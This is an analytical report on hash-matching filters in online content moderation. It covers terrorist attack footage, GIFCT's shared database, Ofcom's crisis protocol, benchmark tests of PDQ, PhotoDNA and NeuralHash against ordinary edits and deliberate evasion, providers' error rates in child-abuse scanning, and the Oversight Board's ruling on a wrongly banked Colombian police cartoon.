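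GIFCT's percentages allow an estimate of how much of the list still concerns Christchurch. About 13 percent of all hashes carry the label of a particular attack, and 30.68 percent of those refer to this one:

2,300,000 × 0.13 × 0.3068 ≈ 92,000 hashes.

These include still images and several hashes of the same version, so they are not comparable with Facebook's 800.

A longer list produces more false matches. If one comparison in ten million gives a false match, errors are independent, and each item has one hash, a filter would wrongly flag about one harmless upload in 12,500 when checking against Facebook's 800 versions, and about one in 25 when checking against all 408,000 items. A platform that used the full list would need a much stricter match threshold, and would miss more altered copies as a result. In the days after an attack, it could use a looser threshold for the new footage alone.

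### Buffalo and later attacks

On 14 May 2022 a gunman who had modelled himself on the Christchurch attacker killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Twitch cut off his live stream within two minutes of the first shots, and at most 28 people had watched any of it. Ofcom reported that millions still saw the footage on other services.

GIFCT opened its database to the footage that afternoon. Over the next 26 hours, members added about 870 distinct items, 740 images and 130 videos (GIFCT, 2022). After a shooting in Memphis that September, they added about 50 in 18 hours, nearly all videos (GIFCT, 2022).

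The fall from 800 videos to 130 does not show whether detection improved, because GIFCT counts the versions that members added. GIFCT's *Incident Response* defines a distinct item as a cluster of hashes whose pictures look the same, or nearly the same, to a person. Fewer clusters could mean that fewer versions circulated or that members found fewer of them. Facebook's figures from 2019 were useful because they showed what share of uploads the filters stopped, which GIFCT's counts do not show.

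Facebook gave Ofcom better evidence of improvement. It said that in 2022 most of what spread on Facebook and Instagram was links to copies on other websites, not the footage itself. If that is right, blocking at upload worked better than it had three years earlier, but people could still reach the video through Facebook. A video hash cannot recognise a link, so the new rule admitting links matters.

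Ofcom credited cooperation between companies with a notable reduction in the spread of attack footage since Christchurch. But when it compared the Buffalo and Memphis attacks, it concluded that the industry's response had played very little role in determining how far each video spread, since GIFCT activated the same protocol both times. It attributed the difference to ideology and to a small, dedicated group of followers who promoted the Buffalo video. Both conclusions can hold if filters reduce the total spread while dedicated followers determine which videos spread furthest, but two attacks are too few to confirm this.

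Old copies also remain online for reasons other than alteration. The Southern Poverty Law Center, an American group that tracks extremism, found dozens of copies of three attack videos on services including X, Facebook and Vimeo. Most of those posted in the first days were direct copies, and the rest differed little from the originals. A good perceptual hash should recognise many of them, so some services were probably not checking for them or had not acted on a match.

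Demand for such filtering has grown. In May 2026 two teenagers attacked a mosque in San Diego, and CBS News reported that they appeared to call themselves "sons" of the Christchurch gunman. GIFCT (2026) again opened the database to the attackers' footage. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists activations for eight attacks of this type between December 2025 and September 2026, compared with eleven in the almost six years from Christchurch to the end of 2024. GIFCT changed its categories in between, so part of the rise may come from the new definitions.

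### The UK's crisis response protocol

The companies' response to Christchurch and Buffalo was largely voluntary. In the UK, Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), a decision of 9 June, adds crisis planning to the codes of practice under the Online Safety Act 2023. Ofcom defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation that seriously threatens public safety in the UK. A surge in certain illegal content, or content harmful to children, must be highly likely to have caused the threat or to result from it. Ofcom's example is the rioting that followed the Southport attack in 2024. An attack abroad qualifies only if it creates such a threat in the UK, so a repeat of Christchurch would not automatically count.

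The measures apply to large services with a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate or threats, and to services of any size with a high risk. Each provider should:

- choose warning signs, such as a jump in complaints, and monitor them;
- name a crisis team that includes senior staff, and deploy it as soon as reasonably practicable;
- decide in advance which systems it will use to contain the surge;
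- record an analysis of its response when the crisis ends or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

During a crisis, large services in scope should also give the police a dedicated contact channel. Providers may meet their legal duties in other ways, but those that follow the codes count as compliant. The measures take effect only after a parliamentary process.

Ofcom leaves the choice of tools to the provider. Its examples include extra moderators, sweeps of trending posts and keyword searches, and it does not ask for hash matching or set an accuracy level. The provider also decides whether a crisis is under way. Ofcom suggests that the provider assess the accuracy of its systems afterwards, but does not require it to do so or to publish the analysis.

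Ofcom accepts that some protocols may put speed before accuracy and remove lawful posts, including journalism and political speech. It considers a higher risk of false positives likely to be proportionate, because crises are rare and the harm can be severe. This view is partly supported by the fact that a filter's precision rises when unlawful copies are more common. If a surge raised their share from one upload in 10,000 to one in 100, the precision of the filter in the earlier example would rise from 9 to about 91 percent with no change to the software. It would fall again when the surge ended, which is a good reason to withdraw emergency settings promptly. But lawful reporting about an attack also surges, and this calculation counts a news report containing the footage as a correct match.

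### Journalism and war evidence

Facebook avoided that difficulty in 2019 by banning every use of the video. Rosen wrote that the ban covered people who shared the video to raise awareness and news reports that showed even a short segment of it. Under such a rule a match is always a violation, so the software does not need to interpret the post. Rosen acknowledged that some users had posted the video to denounce the violence, but neither he nor Sonderby estimated how many of the 1.5 million copies were posted for that reason. Reporters could still describe the attack without the killer's footage.

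Footage from Syria is harder to replace, because it may be the main evidence of a crime. In 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find extremist videos, and removed thousands of videos documenting the war, some from groups that recorded attacks on civilians. The Syrian Archive, which preserves such footage, publicised the losses. YouTube replied that at its scale it sometimes made the wrong call, and it reinstated videos and channels after complaints. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch found that 11 percent of the social media posts its reports had cited as evidence, from Syria and elsewhere, were no longer available, though some uploaders may have deleted their own posts.

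YouTube's 2017 system was a classifier that judged kinds of content, so its removals are not direct evidence about matching. Matching creates a related risk, because a militant group and an archive can post the same video file, one as a boast and the other as evidence. Around 91 percent of the hashes in GIFCT's database are labelled by type of behaviour, and three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. Whether a post glorifies such acts depends heavily on who is posting it and why.

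Members can correct the list by recording whether they agree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 only about 2 percent of hashes had any such feedback, most of it in agreement. Once companies delete the original material at the end of their retention periods, they can no longer check whether its hash belonged there. Fifteen organisations, including the video rights group WITNESS, have urged GIFCT to respect human rights. GIFCT commissioned a review from START, an American research consortium on terrorism, and GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* promised changes during 2025 to make the database more accurate and transparent.

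GIFCT lets each member decide what to do with a match, but this protects war evidence only where a person makes the decision. In 2019, Facebook's software removed matches automatically. When that happens, restoring a post depends on the uploader noticing the removal and being able to complain, and someone who has fled a war may not be able to. Blocks at upload are even harder for outsiders to correct, because the post was never public and there is no dead link for researchers to find.

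## How well image hashes find altered copies: PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

After Christchurch, Facebook could count the copies its filter stopped and those its staff found later, but not the copies that nobody found. Researchers avoid this problem by making the altered copies themselves, so they know how many a hash should match. They test hashes against ordinary editing, as when an app compresses a picture or a user crops it, adds a border or writes a caption across it. They also test them against deliberate attempts to avoid a match, which may succeed even when a hash works well after ordinary editing.

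### The three systems

Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 70 companies use it, including Cloudflare and Dropbox. PhotoDNA uses a fixed, hand-designed calculation to turn a picture into a code of 1,152 binary digits. Microsoft requires users to sign non-disclosure agreements and provides only an emulation of the algorithm, so outsiders have had little chance to examine the original. It also licenses PhotoDNA only for child safety, so a platform could not use it to comply with an order about the Künast meme or the ORF newsreader's photograph. Accuracy claims for PhotoDNA therefore have little relevance to such orders.

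PDQ, which Meta launched in 2019, draws heavily on an older hash called pHash. As *MONET* describes it, pHash turns the picture grey, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform, which separates the broad pattern of light and dark from the fine detail. It keeps 64 numbers describing the broad pattern and records each as 1 or 0, depending on whether it is above or below their median. PDQ does much the same with a 64-by-64 picture and keeps 256 binary digits. Meta has published the code, and companies use PDQ in hash-sharing programmes.

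Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, uses a neural network to produce a code of only 96 bits. Apple proposed running it on customers' devices to check pictures before encryption, which drew widespread criticism over privacy. Researchers test the first-generation version, which outsiders extracted from a device. Apple has since changed the algorithm and kept the new one confidential.

### Ordinary edits

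Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes better than large crops. *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) reports that compression had little effect on any algorithm tested and that resizing had a marked effect on only one, since most shrink the picture first. *MONET* reports that pHash also does not tolerate mirroring.

The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues measures how much these weaknesses matter. The researchers work for a company that develops software for tracing the origin of media, but the company made none of the methods they tested. They built a registry of 98,985 product photographs from online marketplace listings and altered 2,000 of them in 35 ways each, producing 70,000 copies. The alterations included compression, crops, rotations, borders, captions, screenshots and a sequence imitating what happens to a picture on social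 media.

They also put pictures from outside the registry through the same alterations, to see how often each method matched them by mistake. They used half of these pictures to set the match threshold and the other half to check it. A copy counted as found only if the method ranked its original above every other picture in the registry and the match passed the threshold, which allowed one false match in ten million comparisons.

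| Method | Type | Ranked the right original first | Also passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash | Perceptual hash | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| ISCC Image-Code | Perceptual hash | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| PDQ | Perceptual hash | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| PDQ, also comparing mirrored and turned versions | Perceptual hash | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-B | General-purpose image model | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| SSCD | Copy-detection model | 92.9% | 71.2% |
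| Winner of a 2021 copy-detection contest | Copy-detection model | 91.9% | 75.5% |

The benchmark left out PhotoDNA and NeuralHash for licensing reasons. It included an average hash, the type that Ofcom's five-by-five grid illustrates, and that hash found no copies at this false-match rate.

PDQ's 49.5 percent is an average of very good and very bad results. Every method matched almost all copies that had been compressed, resized or changed in brightness or colour. The hashes missed copies when an edit moved the content within the frame, as substantial crops, rotations and borders do. The ISCC Image-Code, an international standard, trims plain borders before computing the hash, and it was the only hash that could still match pictures with a wide border. SSCD recognised most cropped copies. Pictures that appeared only as part of a larger image were the hardest for every method, and even the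 best copy detector missed many of them.

The benchmark gives each of the 35 alterations equal weight, but users make some alterations more often than others. A hash that finds every compressed copy but no cropped ones would have 90 percent recall if nine in ten users reposted a picture as they received it and the tenth cropped it. If half of them cropped it, recall would fall to 50 percent. The mix of alterations depends on the content, so PDQ could perform well on ISIS propaganda and badly on the Christchurch video with the same settings.

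The threshold also rejects more correct matches from the better models than from PDQ. SSCD ranked the right original first for 92.9 percent of the copies, but the threshold cut this to 71.2 percent. PDQ lost only about eight percentage points. A platform can use a looser threshold and recover some of these matches if reviewers check the closest candidate before anyone removes a post, but not if it blocks automatically.

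Results also vary with the type of picture. On a second collection of general photographs, PDQ's score for ranking copies correctly fell from 0.52 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while SSCD's rose from 0.76 to 0.80. Kazempourradi and colleagues caution that the copy detectors had an advantage on this collection, because their developers had trained them on it and the test used the same editing software.

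Cost is a minor obstacle. In the benchmark, computing a million codes costs about $1.29 with PDQ and $2.81 with the contest winner, before the cost of opening the files and searching the list. Licences are a bigger obstacle because the strongest copy detectors were trained on data released for non-commercial use, and Kazempourradi and colleagues conclude that a company cannot ship them as they stand. Among the models they considered safe to use commercially, DINOv2-B did best. A company choosing today would therefore gain about 15 points over plain PDQ, rather than 26, unless it trained its own copy detector.

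### Similar but different pictures

At a rate of one false match per ten million comparisons, a registry of 98,985 pictures should produce about one false match for every hundred uploads whose original is not in the registry. In the test, PDQ wrongly matched 267 of 26,820 such uploads, or 1 percent. If only one upload in 10,000 were an unlawful copy, a 1 percent false match rate would make nearly all flags wrong.

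Near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, make the catalogue unusually hard for image hashes. The researchers removed most of them from the main test. When they left them in and counted each as a separate picture, they had to set such a strict threshold that PDQ found 21.4 percent of the altered copies and no method found more than 24 percent.

How far this counts against the software depends on the filter's purpose. The look-alikes included 54 recoloured or rearranged versions of a registered photograph, which the researchers submitted in 216 tests. SSCD matched them in 139 tests and PDQ in 31. These matches are errors if a service is trying to trace a picture to its exact source. But a platform under an order covering an unlawful photograph and its equivalents has to find recoloured versions, so in that case PDQ's low number is the failure.

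A filter should not treat a different photograph of the same subject as a copy, because a court that bans one picture of a politician has not banned the rest. The hashes almost never confused two photographs of the same product. The highest error rate was 0.7 percent, for SSCD at a somewhat looser setting.

A second check, in which software compares small details of the upload with the stored original, can remove some false matches. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this with PDQ, false matches fell from 267 to 134, while the share of copies found fell only from 49.5 to 48.1 percent. The remaining false matches were mostly near-copies, which share those details too. The check requires the platform to keep the original, which it usually cannot do for child sexual abuse material.

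### Deliberate attempts to avoid a match

Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash against attackers who could compute a picture's hash but could not see how the algorithm worked. The most successful attack evaded PhotoDNA for 92 percent of the 100 test pictures, NeuralHash for up to 28 percent and PDQ for 1 percent. The researchers concluded that all three were notably robust, which fits the PDQ result well but is hard to reconcile with the PhotoDNA result. They also proposed a defence that changes some digits of each hash at random, which reduced the highest evasion rate for PhotoDNA to 27 percent.

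Earlier studies had reported evasion rates of 90 percent for PhotoDNA and 73 percent for PDQ. The new PhotoDNA figure is about the same, but the PDQ figures differ because the earlier study allowed attackers far more attempts on each picture. Madden and colleagues reply that an attacker without limits may always succeed, so a test that sets none is not very informative.

A limit on attempts is realistic if the attacker has to go through the platform, which could notice thousands of failed uploads from one account. It is least realistic for PDQ, whose result depends on it most, because PDQ's code is public and anyone can run it privately as often as they like. Success rates per picture may also understate the problem. After Christchurch, many people shared versions that others had made, so one successful alteration could reach a platform thousands of times.

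Madden and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the new hash was about as far from the original as the hash of an unrelated picture would be. A service with a stricter match threshold would miss copies whose hashes had changed less than that, so its evasion rate for PDQ could exceed 1 percent.

Attackers may also want a harmless picture to match a forbidden one, which could make a platform block lawful posts or waste its reviewers' time. Madden and colleagues did not produce such a match in any of their attempts. An earlier study reported success rates of 83 percent against PhotoDNA and 100 percent against PDQ, but it allowed more visible changes to the picture and counted hashes as matching when they were much less alike.

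The 2026 benchmark assumed attackers who knew the method completely. They evaded every learned image model for all the pictures tested, and PDQ for 22 to 97 percent, depending on how much visible change the test allowed. They could also force false matches against the contest-winning copy detector for up to 100 percent of pictures, but for at most 6 percent against PDQ. A platform that replaced PDQ with a copy detector would find many more cropped pictures but would be easier to trick into blocking pictures it shouldn't.

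Researchers have also tried to rebuild pictures from their hashes, which matters to victims whose images are on a shared list. Madden and colleagues could not recover recognisable faces from PhotoDNA hashes. In the benchmark, a picture rebuilt from a PDQ hash could be matched to its original among 5,000 in 0.2 percent of cases, about ten times the rate of chance, so the hash does reveal a little about the picture.

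### A defence and what it costs

Some of these weaknesses can be repaired without a new hash. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents DualShield, an addition to existing neural-network hashes. Before a picture is published, the software changes it slightly so that its hash is harder to shift. When someone later uploads a possible copy, the software compares many versions of the two pictures, each with a little random noise, and takes the majority result.

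DualShield was tested on eight hashes, including NeuralHash and SSCD. Two of the others, C-PDNA and C-PDQ, have names similar to PhotoDNA and PDQ but are neural networks from a separate project, so the results do not apply to PhotoDNA or PDQ.

| Average over eight hashes | No defence | Noisy comparison only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attackers with full knowledge | 98.6% | 43.8% | 11.8% |
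| Success of attackers without it | 20.6% | 18.0% | 1.3% |

For NeuralHash alone, the success rate fell from 100 to 20.6 percent with full knowledge and from 35.2 to 4.4 percent without it.

A defence could achieve such numbers by matching almost everything, so Sun and colleagues checked how often unrelated pictures collided. For four of the hashes, including NeuralHash and SSCD, the collision rate was 0.0 percent with and without the defence. HybridHash rose from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, and C-PDNA stayed near 6 percent. C-PDQ matched every pair of unrelated pictures in both cases. An attacker cannot evade a filter that matches everything, so C-PDQ's perfect score against attacks is uninformative. Without it, the average success rate for attackers with full knowledge would be 13.5 percent instead of 11.8. The paper gives collision rates to one decimal place, so a rate of one in 2,500, which is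 4,000 times what the 2026 benchmark allowed, would appear as 0.0 percent.

DualShield also made some hashes worse at recognising copies with ordinary edits. The share of copies that SSCD missed after changes such as cropping and rotation rose from 0.5 to 23.6 percent, and the share that NeuralHash missed rose from 0 to 7.7 percent. If users uploaded 10,000 copies of a picture, and skilled attackers with full knowledge made 100 of them, SSCD without the defence would miss about 150 copies, including all 100 from the attackers. With the defence, it would miss about 2,340, nearly all of them copies with ordinary edits. On these figures, the defence reduces the number of missed copies only if attackers made more than about 19 percent of the copies for SSCD, or about 9 percent for NeuralHash.

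The defence is also hard to use for stay-down because its strongest part must be applied before a picture is first published, whereas a court order concerns a picture already in circulation. For such a picture, only the noisy comparison remains, and it barely slows attackers who lack full knowledge. A platform could treat every picture at upload in case a court later banned it, but this would alter all its users' pictures, visibly for some hashes, and copies from other services would still arrive untreated.

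### Error rates from services that scan for child abuse images

A temporary EU regulation from 2021 allows messaging providers to scan private messages voluntarily for child sexual abuse, which privacy law would otherwise restrict, on condition that they publish yearly reports with some data on their errors. The exception was due to expire in April 2026, and Agence Europe's *European Commission extends current exemptions for detection of child sexual abuse material* reports that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to extend it by two years.

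PhotoDNA has the lowest published error rate. The European Commission's report on the *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) gives a false positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion, based on testing. The report cites 2019 testimony to the US Congress by Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop PhotoDNA.

The Commission does not specify whether the rate is per comparison or per picture. Microsoft checked 11.7 billion items worldwide in 2023. If the rate applies to each picture, those checks would have produced fewer than one false match. If it applies to each comparison and the list held a million hashes, they would have produced about 234,000, seven times the 32,000 items that Microsoft identified as abuse material that year. The per-picture reading fits Microsoft's numbers better, unless its list is much shorter or its reviewers discarded many false matches.

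Microsoft's figures also give a rough idea of the whole system's error rate. Even if all 32,000 items had been mistakes, the false positive rate would have been about 2.7 per million items checked, compared with 1 in 100 for PDQ in the product catalogue. This comparison leaves out any flags that reviewers rejected before Microsoft counted the items.

Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate. The other providers divided different things:

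| Provider | 2023 | 2024 | What the provider counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Flags from hash matching that a reviewer did not confirm, out of all flags |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after a complaint, out of all items acted on |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed, out of appeals, of which there was at most one a year |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Cases that software flagged but moderators took no action on |

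Google's error rate is the most informative figure because a person checked what the software flagged. Reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 flags in 2023 and 10 of 1,834 in 2024, so precision was 98.9 percent and then 99.5 percent. With so few rejections, the improvement may be chance. Yubo, a social app, reported much higher error rates, but only for the classifiers it uses to find grooming and uncatalogued abuse images, not for hashes.

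Meta's figure depends on how many people complain. The European Commission's earlier report on the *implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) already warned that rates of this kind do not necessarily match what statisticians mean by false positives. Its data for 2022, set beside the later ones, show why:

| Meta, EU users | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items acted on | 6.6 million | 3.6 million | 1.5 million |
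| Items appealed | 29,000 | 254,500 | 76,900 |
| Items restored | 3,700 | 11,600 | 1,800 |
| Restored, out of items acted on | 0.06% | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Restored, out of appeals | 12.8% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023, Meta's apparent error rate rose almost sixfold, while the number of appeals rose almost ninefold and the share of successful appeals fell by nearly two thirds. A change in how many users appealed is a more likely explanation than a sudden decline in the software. As with YouTube's disputes, the share of items restored is only a minimum for the error rate.

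The European Commission confuses precision with the false positive rate when it discusses classifiers. It reports that Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-safety software, can set its classifier to 99 percent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The first figure does not imply the second. Both can be true only if at least one picture in eleven is abuse material, which may be the case in a test set. At the share of abuse material Microsoft found in 2023, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean that fewer than three flags in a thousand were correct.

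### When the match is right and the picture is lawful

An item may be restored or a flag rejected for two different reasons. The software may have wrongly matched the picture to the hash of a different one. Or the match may be correct, but the picture is not criminal in the jurisdiction that received the report. A stricter matching threshold helps only with the first problem.

Sweden described the second situation to the European Commission. Its police received 23,834 reports in 2024, nearly all from American companies through a US clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Swedish authorities said that not all such reports reflect crimes under Swedish law. They didn't say how many, and some reports concern material found by means other than hash matching, so an error rate for hash matching can't be calculated from their statement.

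Danish police received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, about one for every five reports. There can be fewer cases than reports even when the reports are accurate, because several reports can concern one person, and police may be unable to identify a suspect or may lack the time to pursue every report.

Google's figures may contain both types of error. Its reviewers decide whether a flagged picture is child sexual abuse material, so they would reject both a picture of something else and a true copy of a picture that should not have been on the list. Google and the other providers did not report the two separately. Either error may lead to a blocked account and a police report for the person who sent the picture. False matches call for better matching, while wrongly listed pictures call for a better list or attention to national law.

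### Why laboratory and service figures do not compare

PDQ's 49.5 percent and Google's 0.54 percent are not comparable, because the first is recall, the share of copies found in the benchmark, and the second is the share of flags that were wrong. If Google's users sent 2,000 copies of known abuse images in 2024, the 1,824 confirmed flags would amount to a recall of 91 percent. If they sent 20,000, recall would be 9 percent, and Google would have reported the same 0.54 percent. The provider figures therefore don't measure recall, which is what the laboratory tests measure best.

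The false-match rates are not directly comparable either. The benchmark reports them per comparison or per upload, Meta divides by the number of items it had already removed, and Farid's figure for PhotoDNA has no clear unit. Converting one into another requires the number of uploads and the length of the list, and most providers did not disclose even the number of uploads. The pictures also differ, since product catalogues probably contain far more near-identical designs than private messages do. The thresholds differ as well, because each company sets its own and can change it at any time.

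Laboratory results for one hash also can't be assumed to hold for another. The large benchmark tested PDQ but not PhotoDNA, the hash that the one-in-50-billion claim is about. The tests that included PhotoDNA used 100 pictures and an emulation, and they studied deliberate evasion, whereas most of the copies a service receives may have been changed by no more than compression.

Google told the European Commission that it monitors recall as well as precision when it adjusts its tools. The error figures in the Commission's report cover only wrong flags and reversed decisions.

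## A lawful cartoon in Meta's matching database

Google's error figures may mix wrong matches with wrongly listed pictures. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, ruled on a Facebook cartoon that the software had recognised correctly but that should not have been in the database. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its recommendations do not.

As with the Christchurch video, Meta was enforcing its own rules, not a court order, when it hashed the cartoon and removed the copies.

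### What happened to the cartoon

The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerns a cartoon that a Facebook user posted as a comment in September 2020, when many Colombians were protesting after a police killing. It imitates the crest of the national police. Three officers with raised batons kick and beat a person who lies bleeding beside a book and a pencil, and the motto reads "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick".

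The comment stayed up for 16 months. In January 2022 Meta's software removed it because it matched an image in a Media Matching Service bank. These banks are hash databases, each linked to one of Meta's content rules, and this one was for criminal organisations. Meta can set a bank to check only new uploads or older posts too, which explains how a bank could catch the comment. Only three people had viewed it, and nobody had reported it.

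The user appealed. Meta upheld the removal, but this time because it said the cartoon broke its rule on violence and incitement. When the Board chose the case, Meta reviewed the cartoon again, decided it broke neither rule, and restored the comment about a month after removing it.

Meta had also removed the same image when other users posted it. Of the 215 who appealed, 210 won, or about 98 percent. The user whose case reached the Board was presumably one of the five who lost. Meta reversed the remaining removals, and the penalties on those users' accounts, only after the Board intervened.

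This success rate is much better evidence of how many removals were wrong overall than the 67 percent of disputes that YouTube's uploaders win. Every removal in the Colombian case concerned the same picture, so if 210 were wrong, nearly all the others probably were too. YouTube's disputes each concern a different video, so we can infer little from them about the undisputed claims.

Meta counted the removals but barred the Board from publishing the total, arguing that the number would not accurately reflect the quality of its system. The 215 appeals allow only a loose estimate of the total. In the European Commission's data on child abuse images, Meta's users appealed about 0.4 percent of the company's actions in 2022 and 7 percent in 2023. At those rates, 215 appeals would imply between 3,000 and 49,000 removals. People who lose a political cartoon are probably more willing to appeal than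 people accused of sharing abuse images, so the real number may be near the lower end or below it.

### How the entry got in and why it stayed

Meta told the Board that a reviewer had put the cartoon in the bank by mistake. It also said that two reviewers must agree before an image goes into a bank of this type. The Board did not explain how the cartoon got past this check.

The appeals give a rough idea of how often two reviewers would make the same mistake. On appeal, reviewers wrongly upheld the removal in 5 of 215 cases, or 2.3 percent. If two reviewers each had that chance of error and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong about once in 1,850 times:

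0.023 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00054

That would still put about 54 of every 100,000 lawful images into a bank. The real rate could be higher, because two people who judge the same picture under the same instructions are likely to make the same mistake.

The Board did not say when the cartoon entered the bank, so nobody outside Meta can tell how long it was there. Around the time the user lost the comment, an engineering team received an alert that users were often winning appeals against removals based on the entry. When the Board raised the case about a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the entry. It is unclear whether the engineers ever told the staff who could reassess the cartoon. Meta took the image out of the bank only because the Board had selected the case.

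Until then, each successful appeal restored one person's post but left the cartoon's database entry in place. Reviewers decided 210 times that the cartoon was allowed, while the software continued to flag it as prohibited.

### Wrong matches, wrong entries and lawful contexts

A matching system can remove a lawful post for three reasons:

| Source of overblocking | What goes wrong | Example | What helps |
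|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong match | The software mistakes one picture for another | PDQ's false matches among product photographs | A better hash or a stricter match threshold |
| Wrong entry | The software correctly recognises a picture that should not be on the list | The Colombian cartoon | Checking entries and deleting bad ones |
| Lawful context | The picture belongs on the list, but this post uses it lawfully | A news report that shows a propaganda image | Reading the whole post |

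The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), an American digital rights group, told the Board that the bank seemed to be a list of hashes of content Meta had already judged, not a tool for finding new kinds of violation. The software can therefore be no better than the judgements behind the list. This is less of a problem for an order like those of the Austrian courts, because a judge has examined the one image it covers. The risk is greater when moderators add to a list quickly, or when a platform receives hashes from outside and cannot check the original images.

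One moderator's mistake about a single post normally costs one user one post. Once the image is in a bank, the same mistake costs every user who posts it:

lawful posts removed = copies posted while the entry is in the bank × recall

A better hash therefore makes a wrong entry more harmful. Suppose users post 500 copies of the cartoon a day among 10 million other pictures, and Meta switches to a better hash.

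| Effect of the cartoon's entry | Current hash | Better hash |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Unrelated pictures removed per day | 1 | 0.1 |
| Copies of the cartoon removed per day | 400 | 475 |
| Lawful posts removed in 30 days | about 12,000 | about 14,250 |

The better hash nearly eliminates wrong matches and still removes over 2,000 more lawful posts.

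Laboratory tests cannot detect this harm. Kazempourradi and colleagues used product photographs, none of them forbidden, so they did not have to consider whether an original belonged in their registry. If the cartoon had been among the originals, their test would have counted every copy found as a success rather than a false positive.

Such tests also miss lawful contexts, but deleting the entry is a poor remedy. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations allow posts that report on them, condemn them or discuss them neutrally. The Oversight Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women* (2024) concerns a satirical drawing that Meta removed under those rules and then restored, conceding that it broke none of them. If an image serves as propaganda in some posts and as criticism or war evidence in others, deleting its hash restores the lawful posts but also lets the propaganda back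 in.

Symbols have the same problem. In 2025 the Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* considered three posts showing symbols that hate groups use but that also have other meanings. One was the Odal rune, a letter neo-Nazis have adopted from an old alphabet. The Board upheld Meta's decisions to remove two of the posts and leave the third up, but worried that Meta might be removing too many harmless references. A database entry for such a rune could be right for some posts and wrong for others.

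Appeals can help distinguish an image that was wrongly added to the database from one that belongs there but has some lawful uses. If nearly all appeals succeed, as with the cartoon, the entry is probably wrong. If a third succeed, the image may belong in the database, with a person reviewing each match. The success rate is only a hint, because users who know they broke the rules may not appeal.

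### Stopping a bad entry sooner

The Board made three recommendations:

- Meta should reassess an entry when many users appeal its removals and many of them win.
- It should set a time limit between marking an entry for a second look and deleting it if it turns out to be harmless.
- It should publish error rates for wrongly banked content, separately for each content policy.

In its first recommendation, the Board asked Meta to tell it the appeal rates that trigger a review and to confirm publicly that every bank for forbidden content had such a trigger. Meta accepted this in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, saying that separate teams ran the banks and no single solution would suit them all. Some teams were to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses an entry after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful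 appeals is reasonable. Staff then review the image again. Meta was also building a tool to determine whether errors come from the algorithm making a wrong match or from a reviewer banking the wrong content.

A low trigger would have made a large difference in the cartoon case. In the example with the better hash, an entry left in place for 30 days removes about 14,250 lawful posts, while one deleted after two days removes 950. Meta reported that for some established banks, its teams already pulled heavily appealed entries within 48 hours for possible review.

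Meta (2023) declared the first recommendation complete that November. It had set up a working group to standardise how teams manage the banks, and promised to reassess heavily appealed content "where applicable". It published no trigger rates and did not confirm that all the banks had a trigger. The Oversight Board's *H2 2023 Transparency Report* was fairly generous about this, noting that Meta had been refining how it reassesses such content.

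The time limit took longer. In 2023 Meta postponed its next update on the limit to late 2024 because the banks differed so much. In its report for the second half of 2025, published in March 2026, Meta marked the work as complete and described a new procedure. When an entry produces unusually many matches, the software temporarily stops acting on it so that staff can review the image. If they miss the deadline, the software stops acting on the entry permanently. If they find the image is harmless, they delete it from the bank.

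Under the new procedure, removals stop if staff leave an alert unread past a deadline, whereas in 2022 removals of the cartoon continued when an alert went unread. Meta shared the deadline and the detailed guidance with the Board in confidence, so outsiders cannot check whether the deadline is two days or two months. The Board had also asked for data showing a year's progress towards the goal, but Meta's update mentions only the documentation.

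The new trigger also has weaknesses because it responds to the number of matches. An entry that wrongly removes five posts a week may never set it off, even if every user appeals and wins. A correct entry could set it off in an emergency, when matches surge. Facebook's software blocked 1.2 million copies of the Christchurch video in a day, and a pause during that surge would have let many through. Meta's public description includes no exception for attack footage or child abuse images, though the confidential guidance may contain one.

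Meta's earlier *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025) suggests a more selective trigger. It describes a system that detects when banked content increasingly matches harmless posts. That would spare the Christchurch entries, but the system would need data on which posts are harmless, which can come only from appeals or reviewers. The Board had asked for a similar alarm for symbols. Meta replied that its existing system covered them, and in March 2026 it was still in the early stages of considering extra guidance for the staff who bank symbols.

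### The error rates Meta publishes

Meta declined the third recommendation. It argued that figures for individual banks could confuse people, because matching is one of several steps and a later step may correct an earlier error. That objection is reasonable where a match only sends a post to a reviewer, but it is weaker for the cartoon, where the later step was the appeal. Appeals succeeded for 210 posts but not for the user whose case the Board heard, and they left the entry in place.

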